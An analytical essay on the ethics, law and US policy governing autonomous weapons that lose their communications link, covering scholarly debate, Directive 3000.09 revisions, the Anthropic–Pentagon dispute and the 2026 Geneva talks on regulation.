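In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, objects to the claim that nobody has made the decision to kill. Heller argues that an autonomous weapon decides nothing because it only carries out rules that people wrote, and that when it kills, the people who determined what kinds of target it would attack have decided to kill. Wood similarly describes the weapon as executing a process on a soldier's behalf.

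They are right that responsibility stays with people, but a commander can be responsible for a strike on a lorry without having considered that lorry. The commander in the launcher example decided to attack launchers and would be responsible for the deaths at the clinic, but never weighed those deaths against the value of destroying the tenth launcher.

### Fixed targets also go out of date

The school in Minab shows how badly a judgement about a fixed target can fail. A building's use is unlikely to change during a short flight, but that is reassuring only if somebody has checked the building recently.

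Knowledge of who is near the target goes out of date faster. Heller writes that civilian presence can change a great deal even during the flight of a cruise missile fired from a ship, which he puts at up to 15 minutes. At 800 kilometres an hour, a missile covers only 200 kilometres in that time, so a strike on a more distant target leaves civilians even longer to arrive. Premise 2 is therefore too simple.

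Planners can partly make up for this because they know the address and can watch the site. Suppose they check a workshop beside a bunker at three in the morning on 20 nights and never see anyone. If the nights are independent, then at the 95% confidence level people could still be there as often as one night in seven. This is far from certainty, but it is much more than planners can learn about the surroundings of a launcher they haven't found.

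A known launcher that has moved falls between a pre-programmed target and a target of opportunity. If software can establish that it has found the same vehicle, the earlier judgement that the vehicle is a launcher still applies, but the earlier judgement about the people near it does not.

### Places with few civilians

The argument is much weaker at sea. Heller cites the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who argue that an autonomous weapon need not weigh civilian harm where it fights only other machines, as in missile defence, or where few if any civilians are present, as in an attack on a submarine. Scharre also thought in 2016 that militaries could probably use some autonomous weapons lawfully underwater against military vehicles, if they restricted the time and area enough.

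In such places, most of the judgement consists of identifying the target. If every large vessel in an area is an enemy warship, an officer reviewing each one would make the same decision every time, so approval before launch is enough.

A missile can still misidentify a ship, as a Harpoon did in 1988 when it hit the merchant ship *Jagvivek*. Wood writes that warships have no civilian counterparts "for which they could be reasonably mistaken". That may be true for a sailor with binoculars, but a missile has to tell them apart with its own sensors. Newer missiles can compare more features, so the accident is weak evidence of how often they would make the same mistake.

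Enemy crews can also surrender. Heller and Wood both argue that software doesn't need to know what people are thinking to respect a surrender, because the law protects those who express it clearly through recognised signs such as raised hands or a white flag. A ship can surrender by lowering its flag, which a camera might detect but a torpedo that follows the sound of a propeller cannot.

Wood would answer that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. It doesn't expect the pilot of a fast aircraft to notice a wounded man whom a soldier in the same trench would see. This reasoning is fair to a pilot who had no better way to attack, but it is less convincing when a navy could have sent a weapon with a camera and chose one without.

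Scharre warns that during a crisis, an armed drone on patrol may correctly identify an enemy warship and sink it before any government has decided to go to war. This problem exists even when no civilians are at risk, and recognition software cannot make the decision to go to war, however well it works. In a war that has already begun, against a known fleet on an empty sea, this objection no longer applies, and the argument that the drone lacks a necessary human judgement has little force.

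### Human error and machine error

Premise 4 invites an obvious reply, which is that people are unreliable too. Heller makes this case at length. He argues that critics compare the machine with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and keeps fear and anger under control. No such soldier exists, and he cites a long list of experiments to show it:

- Police officers in a state of high anxiety shot almost one in five suspects who were trying to surrender, nearly twice the rate of calmer officers.
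- Of Norwegian military cadets who had gone largely without sleep, 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.
- American Rangers and Navy SEALs under simulated combat stress showed greater mental impairment than alcohol or sedatives produce.
- Soldiers who had just spent 49 minutes on a demanding mental task were 16% more likely to shoot at the wrong target.

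Most of these results come from people who were frightened or exhausted. A drone operator is usually neither in danger nor severely sleep-deprived, and can ask a colleague to look at the picture. The studies are therefore more relevant to replacing infantry than to replacing drone operators.

A better example for this comparison, from Heller, is the American drone strike on a car in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military expected a suicide attack from a car of that make and model, and its operators discounted signs that they were watching the wrong one. The investigating general blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The operators made this mistake even though they had a communications link, live video and no reason to fear for their own lives.

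Human approval is therefore a weak safeguard when everybody expects the same thing. But software does not remove this kind of mistake if people write it into the instructions. An officer convinced that white cars of a certain model carry bombs can enter that description before launch, and the drone will apply it to every such car it detects.

Heller's claim about machines is also easy to overstate, because it is a prediction. He writes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law of war better than human soldiers, which someone could accept while doubting that today's machines can. For present abilities he cites a Chinese system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about as well as people, and a security scanner that recognised certain weapons with nearly 95% certainty. Image recognition has improved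 since he wrote in 2023, but even a perfect score at sorting product photographs would not show how well software recognises a muddy vehicle under a net. Neither system had to decide whether an attack was worth the harm.

Software can estimate how many civilians a warhead would kill, but Heller accepts that in some environments it will struggle to assess the military advantage and to determine whether the harm is excessive. He also describes two children playing with realistic toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them. A person would be better at seeing that this is a game. Heller replies by making the soldier a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has just lost a friend, and who may well shoot. That is a good reason to doubt the recruit, but it doesn't make the machine any better at recognising the game.

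*An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, by Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, is more optimistic. Deptula argues that automatic target recognition can significantly reduce misidentification caused by human error, because fatigue, hunger and stress do not affect it. He thinks well-designed autonomous weapons could apply force more ethically than any other means, and he opposes both bans and heavy restrictions. His case is about what such weapons might do, and he gives no error rates to show how they perform now.

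He argues that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate because they can, by definition, select targets. This plainly does not follow, because a weapon that can select targets may select the wrong ones, such as every vehicle with a red cross on its roof.

Deptula's own experience is more useful. When he commanded the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, the Iraqi military placed air-defence weapons near legally protected sites. He ordered attacks with inert bombs, which contain no explosive and destroy a target by hitting it, because an explosion would have made those strikes unlawful. He expects autonomous weapons to be even more precise. But the inert bombs worked because people knew what was beside each target and changed the weapon to suit it. A drone already in flight with an ordinary warhead could not have made that change.

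A fair test would give a machine and a remote operator the same pictures from the same kind of mission and count the wrong attacks each would make. If the machine made fewer across many settings, including ones its developers had not planned for, premise 4 would be false for that kind of mission. So far, the evidence that people err is far more detailed than the evidence that machines judge well, so the safest version of premise 4 is that nobody has yet shown machines to be reliable enough.

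### Waiting for a person

Premise 5 is true by definition when no signal can get through and no one can reach the aircraft before the target leaves. The disagreement is over how often that happens. Scharre describes a radar-hunting drone that searches on its own but fires only after a person has approved a picture of the radar and its surroundings. Even a very slow link can carry such a picture in seconds.

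Even an intermittent link may be enough. Suppose gaps in the jamming come at random, once every *g* minutes on average, and each lasts long enough to send a picture and receive an answer. If the target stays for *s* minutes, the chance that a person can decide before it leaves is 1 − *e*^(−*s*/*g*).

| Time the target stays | A gap every 10 minutes on average | A gap every hour on average |
|---|---|---|
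| 5 minutes | 39% | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 39% |
| 3 hours | almost 100% | 95% |

A strike on a dug-in gun can usually wait for a human decision, but a launcher that fires and drives off within five minutes will usually be gone before a human can decide. Jamming is uneven in practice, since an enemy may jam hardest around the most important targets.

Two arguments for autonomous weapons are also reasons to wait before striking. Heller notes that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold its fire longer than a frightened soldier. Deptula adds that unmanned aircraft can usually stay over an area longer than crewed ones, which gives them more time to observe before using force. An aircraft that has time to keep watching often has time to try to contact a person.

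However, waiting is also risky. If the launcher is about to fire at a city, the people who die because the drone held back count as much as those a mistaken strike would kill. The argument from a missing judgement establishes only that nobody has compared the two dangers in the case at hand, not that holding back is always better.

### A fault in every copy

For his argument from risk, Scharre makes the more generous assumption that an autonomous weapon can perform its task lawfully under most conditions. He then asks how much damage it could do after something goes wrong and before a person could stop it. This damage potential, as he calls it, depends on how destructive the weapon is, how far it can travel, how much ammunition it carries and how long the fault can continue.

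He compares four weapons that might use the same software to recognise enemy radars. The two drones are hypothetical.

| Weapon | Who approves the particular radar | What one recognition fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The person who fires it | Cause one wrong hit, on something the missile can detect during its short flight |
| Harpy | Nobody | Cause one wrong hit, anywhere in the wide area it searches |
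| Drone that asks before firing | A person, over the link | Cause one wrong hit, after which the person can refuse the next request |
| Drone that chooses alone | Nobody | Cause a wrong hit with every missile on board, during a flight of perhaps 8 to 24 hours |

The danger grows when many weapons run the same software. Scharre cites typical rates of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which the most rigorous testing has reduced to 0.1 to 0.5. Even at the lowest rate, a million lines would contain about 100 errors. Most would do little harm, but one can affect a whole group of aircraft. When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, their computers shut down. Testing had not found the problem, even though the crossing was foreseeable.

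People make mistakes too, but they seldom all make the same one at once. Suppose 100 operators each have an independent 1% chance of attacking a friendly vehicle on a given day. On average one will, and the chance that ten or more will is less than one in ten million. Now suppose 100 drones share a flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing that day and making every drone attack a friendly vehicle. The average is again one mistaken attack, but there is now a 1% chance of 100. Two forces can have the same average error rate and very different chances of a disaster, so Scharre's argument holds even if Heller is right that machines will err less often than people.

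An enemy can make this worse by looking for the flaw. Researchers have produced pictures that look like static to people but that image-recognition software labelled as animals or objects with more than 99.6% confidence. If an enemy found a pattern that made a drone attack its own side, the same pattern might work on every copy of that drone.

Scharre's main evidence that people can limit such damage comes from the Patriot air-defence system. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado as a missile that homes on radars. The battery's crew approved the shot, which killed both men in the aircraft. Commanders then kept Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, an operator responded to a false missile warning by making a battery ready, apparently without realising or remembering that in its current mode this amounted to an order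 to fire. The battery fired and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

People were in the loop both times and failed to prevent the deaths. But Scharre argues that they stopped the weapon after each accident, whereas a Patriot that nobody could switch off might have kept mistaking friendly aircraft for missiles until it ran out of ammunition. The record partly supports him, since the precautions taken after the loss of the Tornado prevented a repeat of that error, but not a different one about ten days later.

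Diversity among human planners also protects less than calculated when they share a faulty database, as they did before the Belgrade and Minab strikes. But planners can at least list and check every aim point before launch, whereas nobody can list in advance what a faulty area-search weapon will attack.

A cheap drone that explodes on impact can make only one mistaken attack, so it can do little damage by itself. But a force that sends hundreds in a day can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times. It could limit this by launching a few and checking what they hit before sending more. That takes time, and without a link to the drones, the force needs another way to see the results.

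### Whether such aircraft are worth buying

Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, claims that unmanned combat aircraft are worth buying for a major war only if they can attack without live control. An enemy in such a war is likely to jam heavily, and an expensive aircraft that can't attack once it loses contact would be idle when it was most needed. If the aircraft can bomb only fixed targets, a cruise missile may do the same job and doesn't have to return to base.

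Bronk's condition conflicts with the five-premise argument only if engaging means choosing new targets. A Tomahawk already engages targets without live control, and so does a drone that completes an attack after its pilot has marked a target. An unmanned aircraft could meet the condition in either way while people still chose all its targets.

If Bronk means that the aircraft must also attack targets nobody has chosen, his claim seems too strong. An aircraft may be worth its price for finding targets, jamming radars or relaying other aircraft's signals, even if it never chooses a target. Deptula describes a new generation of American unmanned aircraft, called collaborative combat aircraft, that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The fighter pilots may still have a short-range link to them when satellite links are unavailable. It is uncertain whether enough of these short-range links would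 survive in a major war. If they would not, the case for Bronk's view is stronger.

Deptula and Scharre could both be right. An aircraft that chooses its own targets might be the only kind worth having in a major war and still be a serious danger to its owner's troops. Scharre acknowledges that such weapons could be useful against targets that appear when communications are down, and asks militaries to weigh that benefit against the risk. Deptula fears that countries which hold back will lose to Russia or China. Military need may justify accepting more civilian deaths to destroy a launcher, but it doesn't make software better at telling a launcher from a timber lorry.

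### Which premises carry the conclusion

The argument depends mostly on the claims that an attack needs a judgement about the particular target, and that present machines cannot make that judgement reliably. If the first claim is accepted, it follows almost by definition that nobody has made the judgement about a target nobody has seen. The claim that no person can help in time is true when there is no communication at all, but often false otherwise. The claim that information about planned targets goes out of date slowly matters only for the contrast between the two kinds of strike, and it holds better for buildings than for the people around them.

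The conclusion is strongest for vehicles and buildings among civilians, where one truck can differ from another in ways that would change an officer's decision. The strike in Zaporizhzhia is a harder case, because people had reportedly chosen the petrol station. Under this argument, an army must make a judgement about the target, but a bad judgement would meet that requirement.

The conclusion fails, or nearly fails, for enemy warships on an empty sea and military radars in open desert, if the search area and time are limited enough for one decision to cover every likely target. Scharre's argument still applies in these cases, because a fault shared by the weapons could make them attack friendly ships or radars. A navy might reasonably accept that risk for a dozen torpedoes that can run for an hour, but refuse it for a fleet of drones that can search for a day.

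## What law and policy require when the link is lost

No treaty on the conduct of war mentions communications links. A drone that has lost contact comes under the same rules as an artillery shell, and those rules bind the people who plan and launch the attack. The main rules, listed in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

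The detailed wording is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine have joined it. The United States and Israel have not, but both accept the basic rules as customary law. Under the protocol, an attack is indiscriminate if it is "not directed at a specific military objective". It is disproportionate if the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take.

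### Cancelling an attack that nobody can reach

Most of Article 57 applies before launch. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give up the plan if the expected harm is excessive. Even after the attack has begun, the attackers must cancel or suspend it if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

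Suppose a cruise missile without a link is 20 minutes from an ammunition bunker when a surveillance picture shows a column of refugees resting beside the bunker. The officers who launched the missile know they should cancel the strike but have no way to do it.

In the Red Cross's study of customary law, the rule is that each side must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack, so the duty lasts only as long as somebody can still reach the weapon. One could argue for a stricter reading, under which the launch was unlawful from the start because the officers gave up the ability to cancel. That reading is less workable because it would outlaw every artillery shell, unguided rocket and ballistic missile, and the governments that negotiated the protocol owned vast numbers of them.

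The duties before launch matter more when a weapon can't be contacted in flight. If a navy owns both the Block IV Tomahawk, which has a link, and an older model without one, it has a legal reason to choose the Block IV when it expects civilians to move near the target. If it has only the older missile, it has to plan before launch for whatever could change during the flight. It might attack at night, use a smaller warhead or leave the target alone.

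It is easy to overestimate how much a link helps. Suppose that in a share *c* of strikes, something changes during the flight that ought to stop the attack. Somebody notices in time with probability *v*, and the link works with probability *l*. The share of strikes that wrongly go ahead is

*c*(1 − *vl*).

If *c* is 2% and the other two are each 50%, then out of 200 strikes, three wrongly go ahead instead of four. If jamming reduces *l* to 10%, the figure rises to 3.8. Planners who expect heavy jamming therefore can't use the link to justify an attack they would otherwise have rejected.

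An attacker who switches off a working link to keep a stealthy drone hidden has a weaker defence for failing to cancel a strike than one whose link the enemy has jammed, because cancelling was feasible until the attacker cut the link. A drone can usually receive an order to abort without transmitting, so the attacker would need a separate reason for turning off the receiver.

Software could carry out some of the precautions that Article 57 requires. If a drone can detect a crowd and break off its attack, its users would struggle to argue that turning this function on was not feasible. But Article 57 places the duty on people, so a programmed rule for breaking off is best understood as a precaution they took before launch. The rule protects civilians only in situations its programmers foresaw.

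Lawyers have not settled what counts as one attack when a weapon searches an area for targets. If the launch and everything that follows are a single attack, the commander can weigh the expected harm once for the whole search. If each choice of a target is a new attack, someone has to weigh the harm each time, which is impossible without a link. The difference is greatest for an aircraft that carries several missiles.

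An attack must be directed at a specific military objective. A search of open desert for a type of radar that only the enemy operates can plausibly meet this test. A search for fuel tankers on a public road is much harder to defend, because civilian tankers fit the description too.

### The American clause on lost communications

American policy once had an explicit rule for lost communications. The Department of Defense set it in the original text of Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. The rule covered unmanned platforms carrying semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Designers had to ensure that, if communications failed or became degraded, the system "does not autonomously select and engage" targets that no authorised operator had previously selected. An administrative amendment in 2017 left the rule unchanged.

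The clause restricted only new targets, so an aircraft that lost its link could still attack those an operator had already selected. Scharre later made the same distinction in his fail-safe rule.

The clause excluded any system that would choose its own targets after losing contact from the category that could skip senior review. Three senior officials could still approve such a system, so the clause was not an absolute ban.

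The Department of Defense removed the sentence when it rewrote the directive in 2023, without adding an equivalent. Scharre does not comment on the deletion in his notes on the new text. Other provisions cover much of what the sentence said, which limits the effect of removing it.

Under the 2012 clause, a drone needed senior approval if a person approved each target while its link worked but the drone chose targets itself when the link failed. It still needs that approval under the 2023 text, which requires a review of any weapon with an autonomous mode, even if the weapon also has a semi-autonomous one.

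The two versions differ more on mistakes. The 2012 clause directly required designers to prevent errors such as a drone switching from the marked truck it should follow to another after losing contact. The 2023 directive has only a general duty to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by jamming and degraded communications. It defines minimising as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. This may be more realistic, since no weapon is free of errors, but it gives testers no clear threshold for failure.

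The 2023 rewrite also created a new dependence on the link. Under the 2012 version, supervised defensive weapons could skip senior review if they protected crewed bases or vehicles. Scharre notes that people were then beside the weapon and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 exemption also covers weapons located elsewhere on a network and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. An uncrewed ship could therefore carry an air-defence gun whose supervisors are hundreds of kilometres away. No provision explicitly requires the gun to stop firing if they lose contact, but a strict reader would conclude that it must, because nobody would be supervising it.

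### Whether the 2023 text still applies

The Pentagon's deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether a new text has replaced the 2023 version. The White House memorandum that ordered the update in June also requires the department to review the directive every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*.

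A replacement directive could restore the 2012 sentence, leave the matter to the general rules, or explicitly allow more freedom after a link fails. The memorandum does not specify which. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes its instruction to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", which either a cautious or a permissive directive could satisfy.

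### Limits on time, area and targets

The 2012 directive required a weapon to complete its attack within the time its commander and operators intended. The 2023 version adds a geographic limit and allows for other limits. Like a jammer, an attack drone that can't stay within these limits and can't get input from an operator must end the attack. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

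However, the directive sets no maximum area or duration. A drone that searches 10,000 square kilometres for a day is within the directive's limits if its commander intended that. When a drone's permitted time to attack runs out, it still has to come down somewhere with its warhead, and planners need to choose that place beforehand.

The most useful addition for sorting strikes is the definition of "specific target groups", which semi-autonomous weapons may attack as well as individual targets. Nobody had defined the term until 2023. The Department of Defense now gives the examples of a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, and excludes a general class or type, such as one model of tank. Tan treats the exclusion of broad categories such as "any armored vehicle" as something the examples suggest, but the exclusion is explicit in the definition.

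Tan's argument is stronger in a harder case. A reconnaissance aircraft finds a formation of tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. The tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive, and Tan asks whether the drones may look for them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be ten kilometres from where the aircraft saw it by the time the drones take off. The search area would then be about 314 square kilometres, and it would keep growing while the drones fly. Any enemy tank in that area would look like part of the formation, so the drones would be searching for a type of vehicle, even though people selected the original group. A short time limit on the search would keep the attack closer to what people approved.

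Target lock causes fewer problems, because the directive explicitly classifies guidance towards a selected target as semi-autonomous. The same category covers homing missiles that look for their target only after launch. Their users must follow tactics that maximize the chance that the missile can detect only the selected target when its sensor switches on. A drone that searches again for a lost truck could arguably qualify on an empty road, but in traffic its users could not expect it to find only the truck they had marked.

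### What the senior review examines

An area-search weapon must normally pass the senior review before formal development and again before fielding. At the first stage, officials check that the design allows for human judgement, stays within its time and area limits, and accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for evidence that the weapon and its training work under realistic conditions, and for a system to monitor changes that could cause failures.

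A weapon needs a new review if its software, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change beyond what officials approved. For example, a drone approved for finding radars in a desert would need a new review before it could be used to hunt trucks near a town. The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram these weapons quickly. That helps them correct faults, but it also makes it easy for a unit under pressure to add a new kind of target without asking for approval.

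In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Scharre points out that the 2012 text listed the three officials who could request a waiver with "and", while the 2023 text uses "or", so in theory one official can now ask alone. The 2023 text also drops the 2012 ban on waiving the legal review, although other parts of the directive still require a legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for limits on these waivers.

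A survey from October 2026 gives some idea of how closely project teams follow such guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. The survey is not evidence that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, because the tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, some of the projects were at an early stage, and some were not weapons. The office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, so few people were available to help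 project teams apply them.

### The human in the loop that the directive does not require

Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop for every attack, although Pentagon officials, researchers and world leaders often say it does. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that they let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon can meet that standard if people exercise enough judgement when they design it, test it and decide where to send it.

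Nobody has set out what level is appropriate. According to Tan, the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. The vague wording sensibly allows for the difference between an empty sea and a city, but it gives outsiders little basis for proving that a particular weapon falls short. The directive describes how officials can approve offensive weapons of this kind, so its text does not support Tan's firm conclusion that the United States does not currently authorise them.

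A Pentagon official added to the confusion in June 2026 by telling Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may describe current practice, but the Pentagon could change its practice without changing the directive. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg report, reports that the military revised its targeting doctrine in April but did not publish the new edition. That edition envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

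An enemy can jam the link used to monitor a drone, so a policy that relies on monitoring also has to specify whether a drone that loses contact waits or continues unsupervised.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, a public dispute arose over the gap between what the directive allows and what people assume it forbids. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, wanted its Pentagon contract to guarantee that the military would not use the company's technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

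Anthropic's condition was stricter than the Pentagon's policy. No law or directive bans fully autonomous weapons outright, so a promise to obey the law would not have ruled them out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough for such weapons, but accepted that the country might one day need them. The argument for human judgement relies on a similar premise about present machines. The Pentagon could reply that elected governments should decide how to fight wars, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation.

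AP reports that President Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. The company sued. By late October, it had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

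Mondaq reports that the June memorandum requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable an AI system, materially change it or prevent the government from using it. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, as far as the law allows. These terms make it harder for suppliers to impose limits that are not in the directive.

The dispute bears only indirectly on a drone without a link. A model as large as Claude normally runs in a data centre, and a small drone that has lost contact can't reach it. Such a model is more likely to affect the strike beforehand, for example by sorting intelligence or helping to write the drone's software. A ban on using such models in fully autonomous weapons would need to make clear whether it covers that kind of help.

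### Proposals in Congress

Directive 3000.09 is an internal instruction of the US Department of Defense, which can rewrite it. Congress has mainly asked for information. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify the relevant committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The following year's act added regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

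Some members of Congress want the law to require a minimum level of human involvement. In March 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, introduced a bill that would stop the Defense Department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. How such a law would affect a weapon without a link depends on when a human must give the authorisation and what it must cover.

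- If a person must authorise the attack just before impact, the law would ban cruise missiles without a link and drones that finish an attack alone.
- If a person must choose the particular target at any time before the attack, it would allow both of those and stop area-search weapons.
- If a person may authorise a kind of target within an area, it would allow all of them.

Requiring a person to choose the particular target would best match the old lost-communications clause. It would be stricter than that clause, because senior officials could no longer approve an exception. It would also stop a torpedo from searching for enemy warships in a sea empty of civilians, where the case against autonomous attack is weakest. Legislators could exempt places without civilians, but they would then have to define such a place and decide who confirms that no civilians are there.

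### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that after a conference in Geneva in November 2026, the Committee again urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

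Its 2021 position is that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It also calls on states to limit how long each weapon operates, how far it ranges and how many attacks it makes, so that a person can still exercise judgement over a specific attack, and to ensure that people can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

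The American directive also sets limits on time and area, but it lacks most of the other restrictions. Some of its exemptions from senior review cover only weapons that attack equipment, but it doesn't forbid autonomous attacks on people. The Red Cross's last condition is the hardest to meet under jamming. A weapon without a link can switch itself off after a set time, but nobody can intervene if something goes wrong before then. If states adopted this condition and didn't accept an automatic cut-off as enough, they would in effect ban most area-search weapons that work without a link.

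### The expert group and the Geneva conference

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts worked on a text for several years, and a draft from November 2024 covered systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. The draft called for human judgement and control suited to the context, and for limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation.

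"Suited to the context" is as open to interpretation as the American term "appropriate". That vagueness probably made agreement easier, but a government that wanted to use an area-search weapon could argue that careful planning before launch was all the control the context allowed. Anews reports that before the 2026 conference the experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be legally binding.

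The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on Saturday, 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Diplomats cited by InfoCom, a Greek technology site, said that some formal meetings had been cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure.

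The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because states have moved from discussing a text to developing one, but nothing obliges them to finish it or accept limits.

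LB.ua lists Ukraine, which has tested such weapons and is under attack from them, among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. Support for a protocol does not commit Ukraine to any particular limit.

Some observers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where a few governments could not stop the others. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions came about this way. They changed the behaviour of many countries, but the United States and Russia joined neither. Anews reports that in October 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. A separate treaty could therefore have many members, but it would do little for people in Zaporizhzhia if Russia stayed out.

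### Three strikes under the rules

In the following three examples, nobody can reach the weapon at the end of the strike. A cruise missile flies to a known ammunition bunker. A small drone finishes its attack on a military truck after its pilot has marked the truck and lost the link. Another drone searches 50 kilometres of public road for fuel tankers.

| Rule | Missile sent to the bunker | Drone locked onto the truck | Drone searching for tankers |
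|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Lawful if people verified the target and did not expect excessive harm | Lawful on the same conditions, if the pilot allowed for what could change before impact | Very hard to justify if civilian tankers use the road |
| US clause of 2012 | Does not restrict a target chosen before launch | Allows the attack on the marked truck | Requires senior approval |
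| US directive of 2023 | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Autonomous, so two senior reviews unless waived |
| Law requiring human authorisation | Allowed if approval before launch is enough | Allowed if approval before the link fails is enough | Allowed only if approving a kind of target is enough |
| Red Cross proposal | Outside the proposed limits, because people chose the target | Probably outside them, unless the software can change targets | Ruled out, because civilians are present and nobody can intervene |
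| UN experts' draft of 2024 | Outside the draft | Unclear, because the software has to identify the truck again | Covered, with control suited to the context |

The searching drone is the only one that every rule restricts or might restrict. But the American directive governs who must approve the weapon, while the law of armed conflict governs each use of it. Senior officials could approve the drone for a road that only an army uses, and a commander could still break the law by sending it down a public road.

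Any treaty that distinguished pre-programmed strikes from attacks on targets of opportunity would be difficult to verify. A missile silo is visible from space, but the same small drone can fly to fixed coordinates on one flight and search for targets on the next. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision. An inspector could confirm that the drone has a radio and an approval button, but would need access to the software loaded before each flight to find out whether the drone waits for approval after losing the link.
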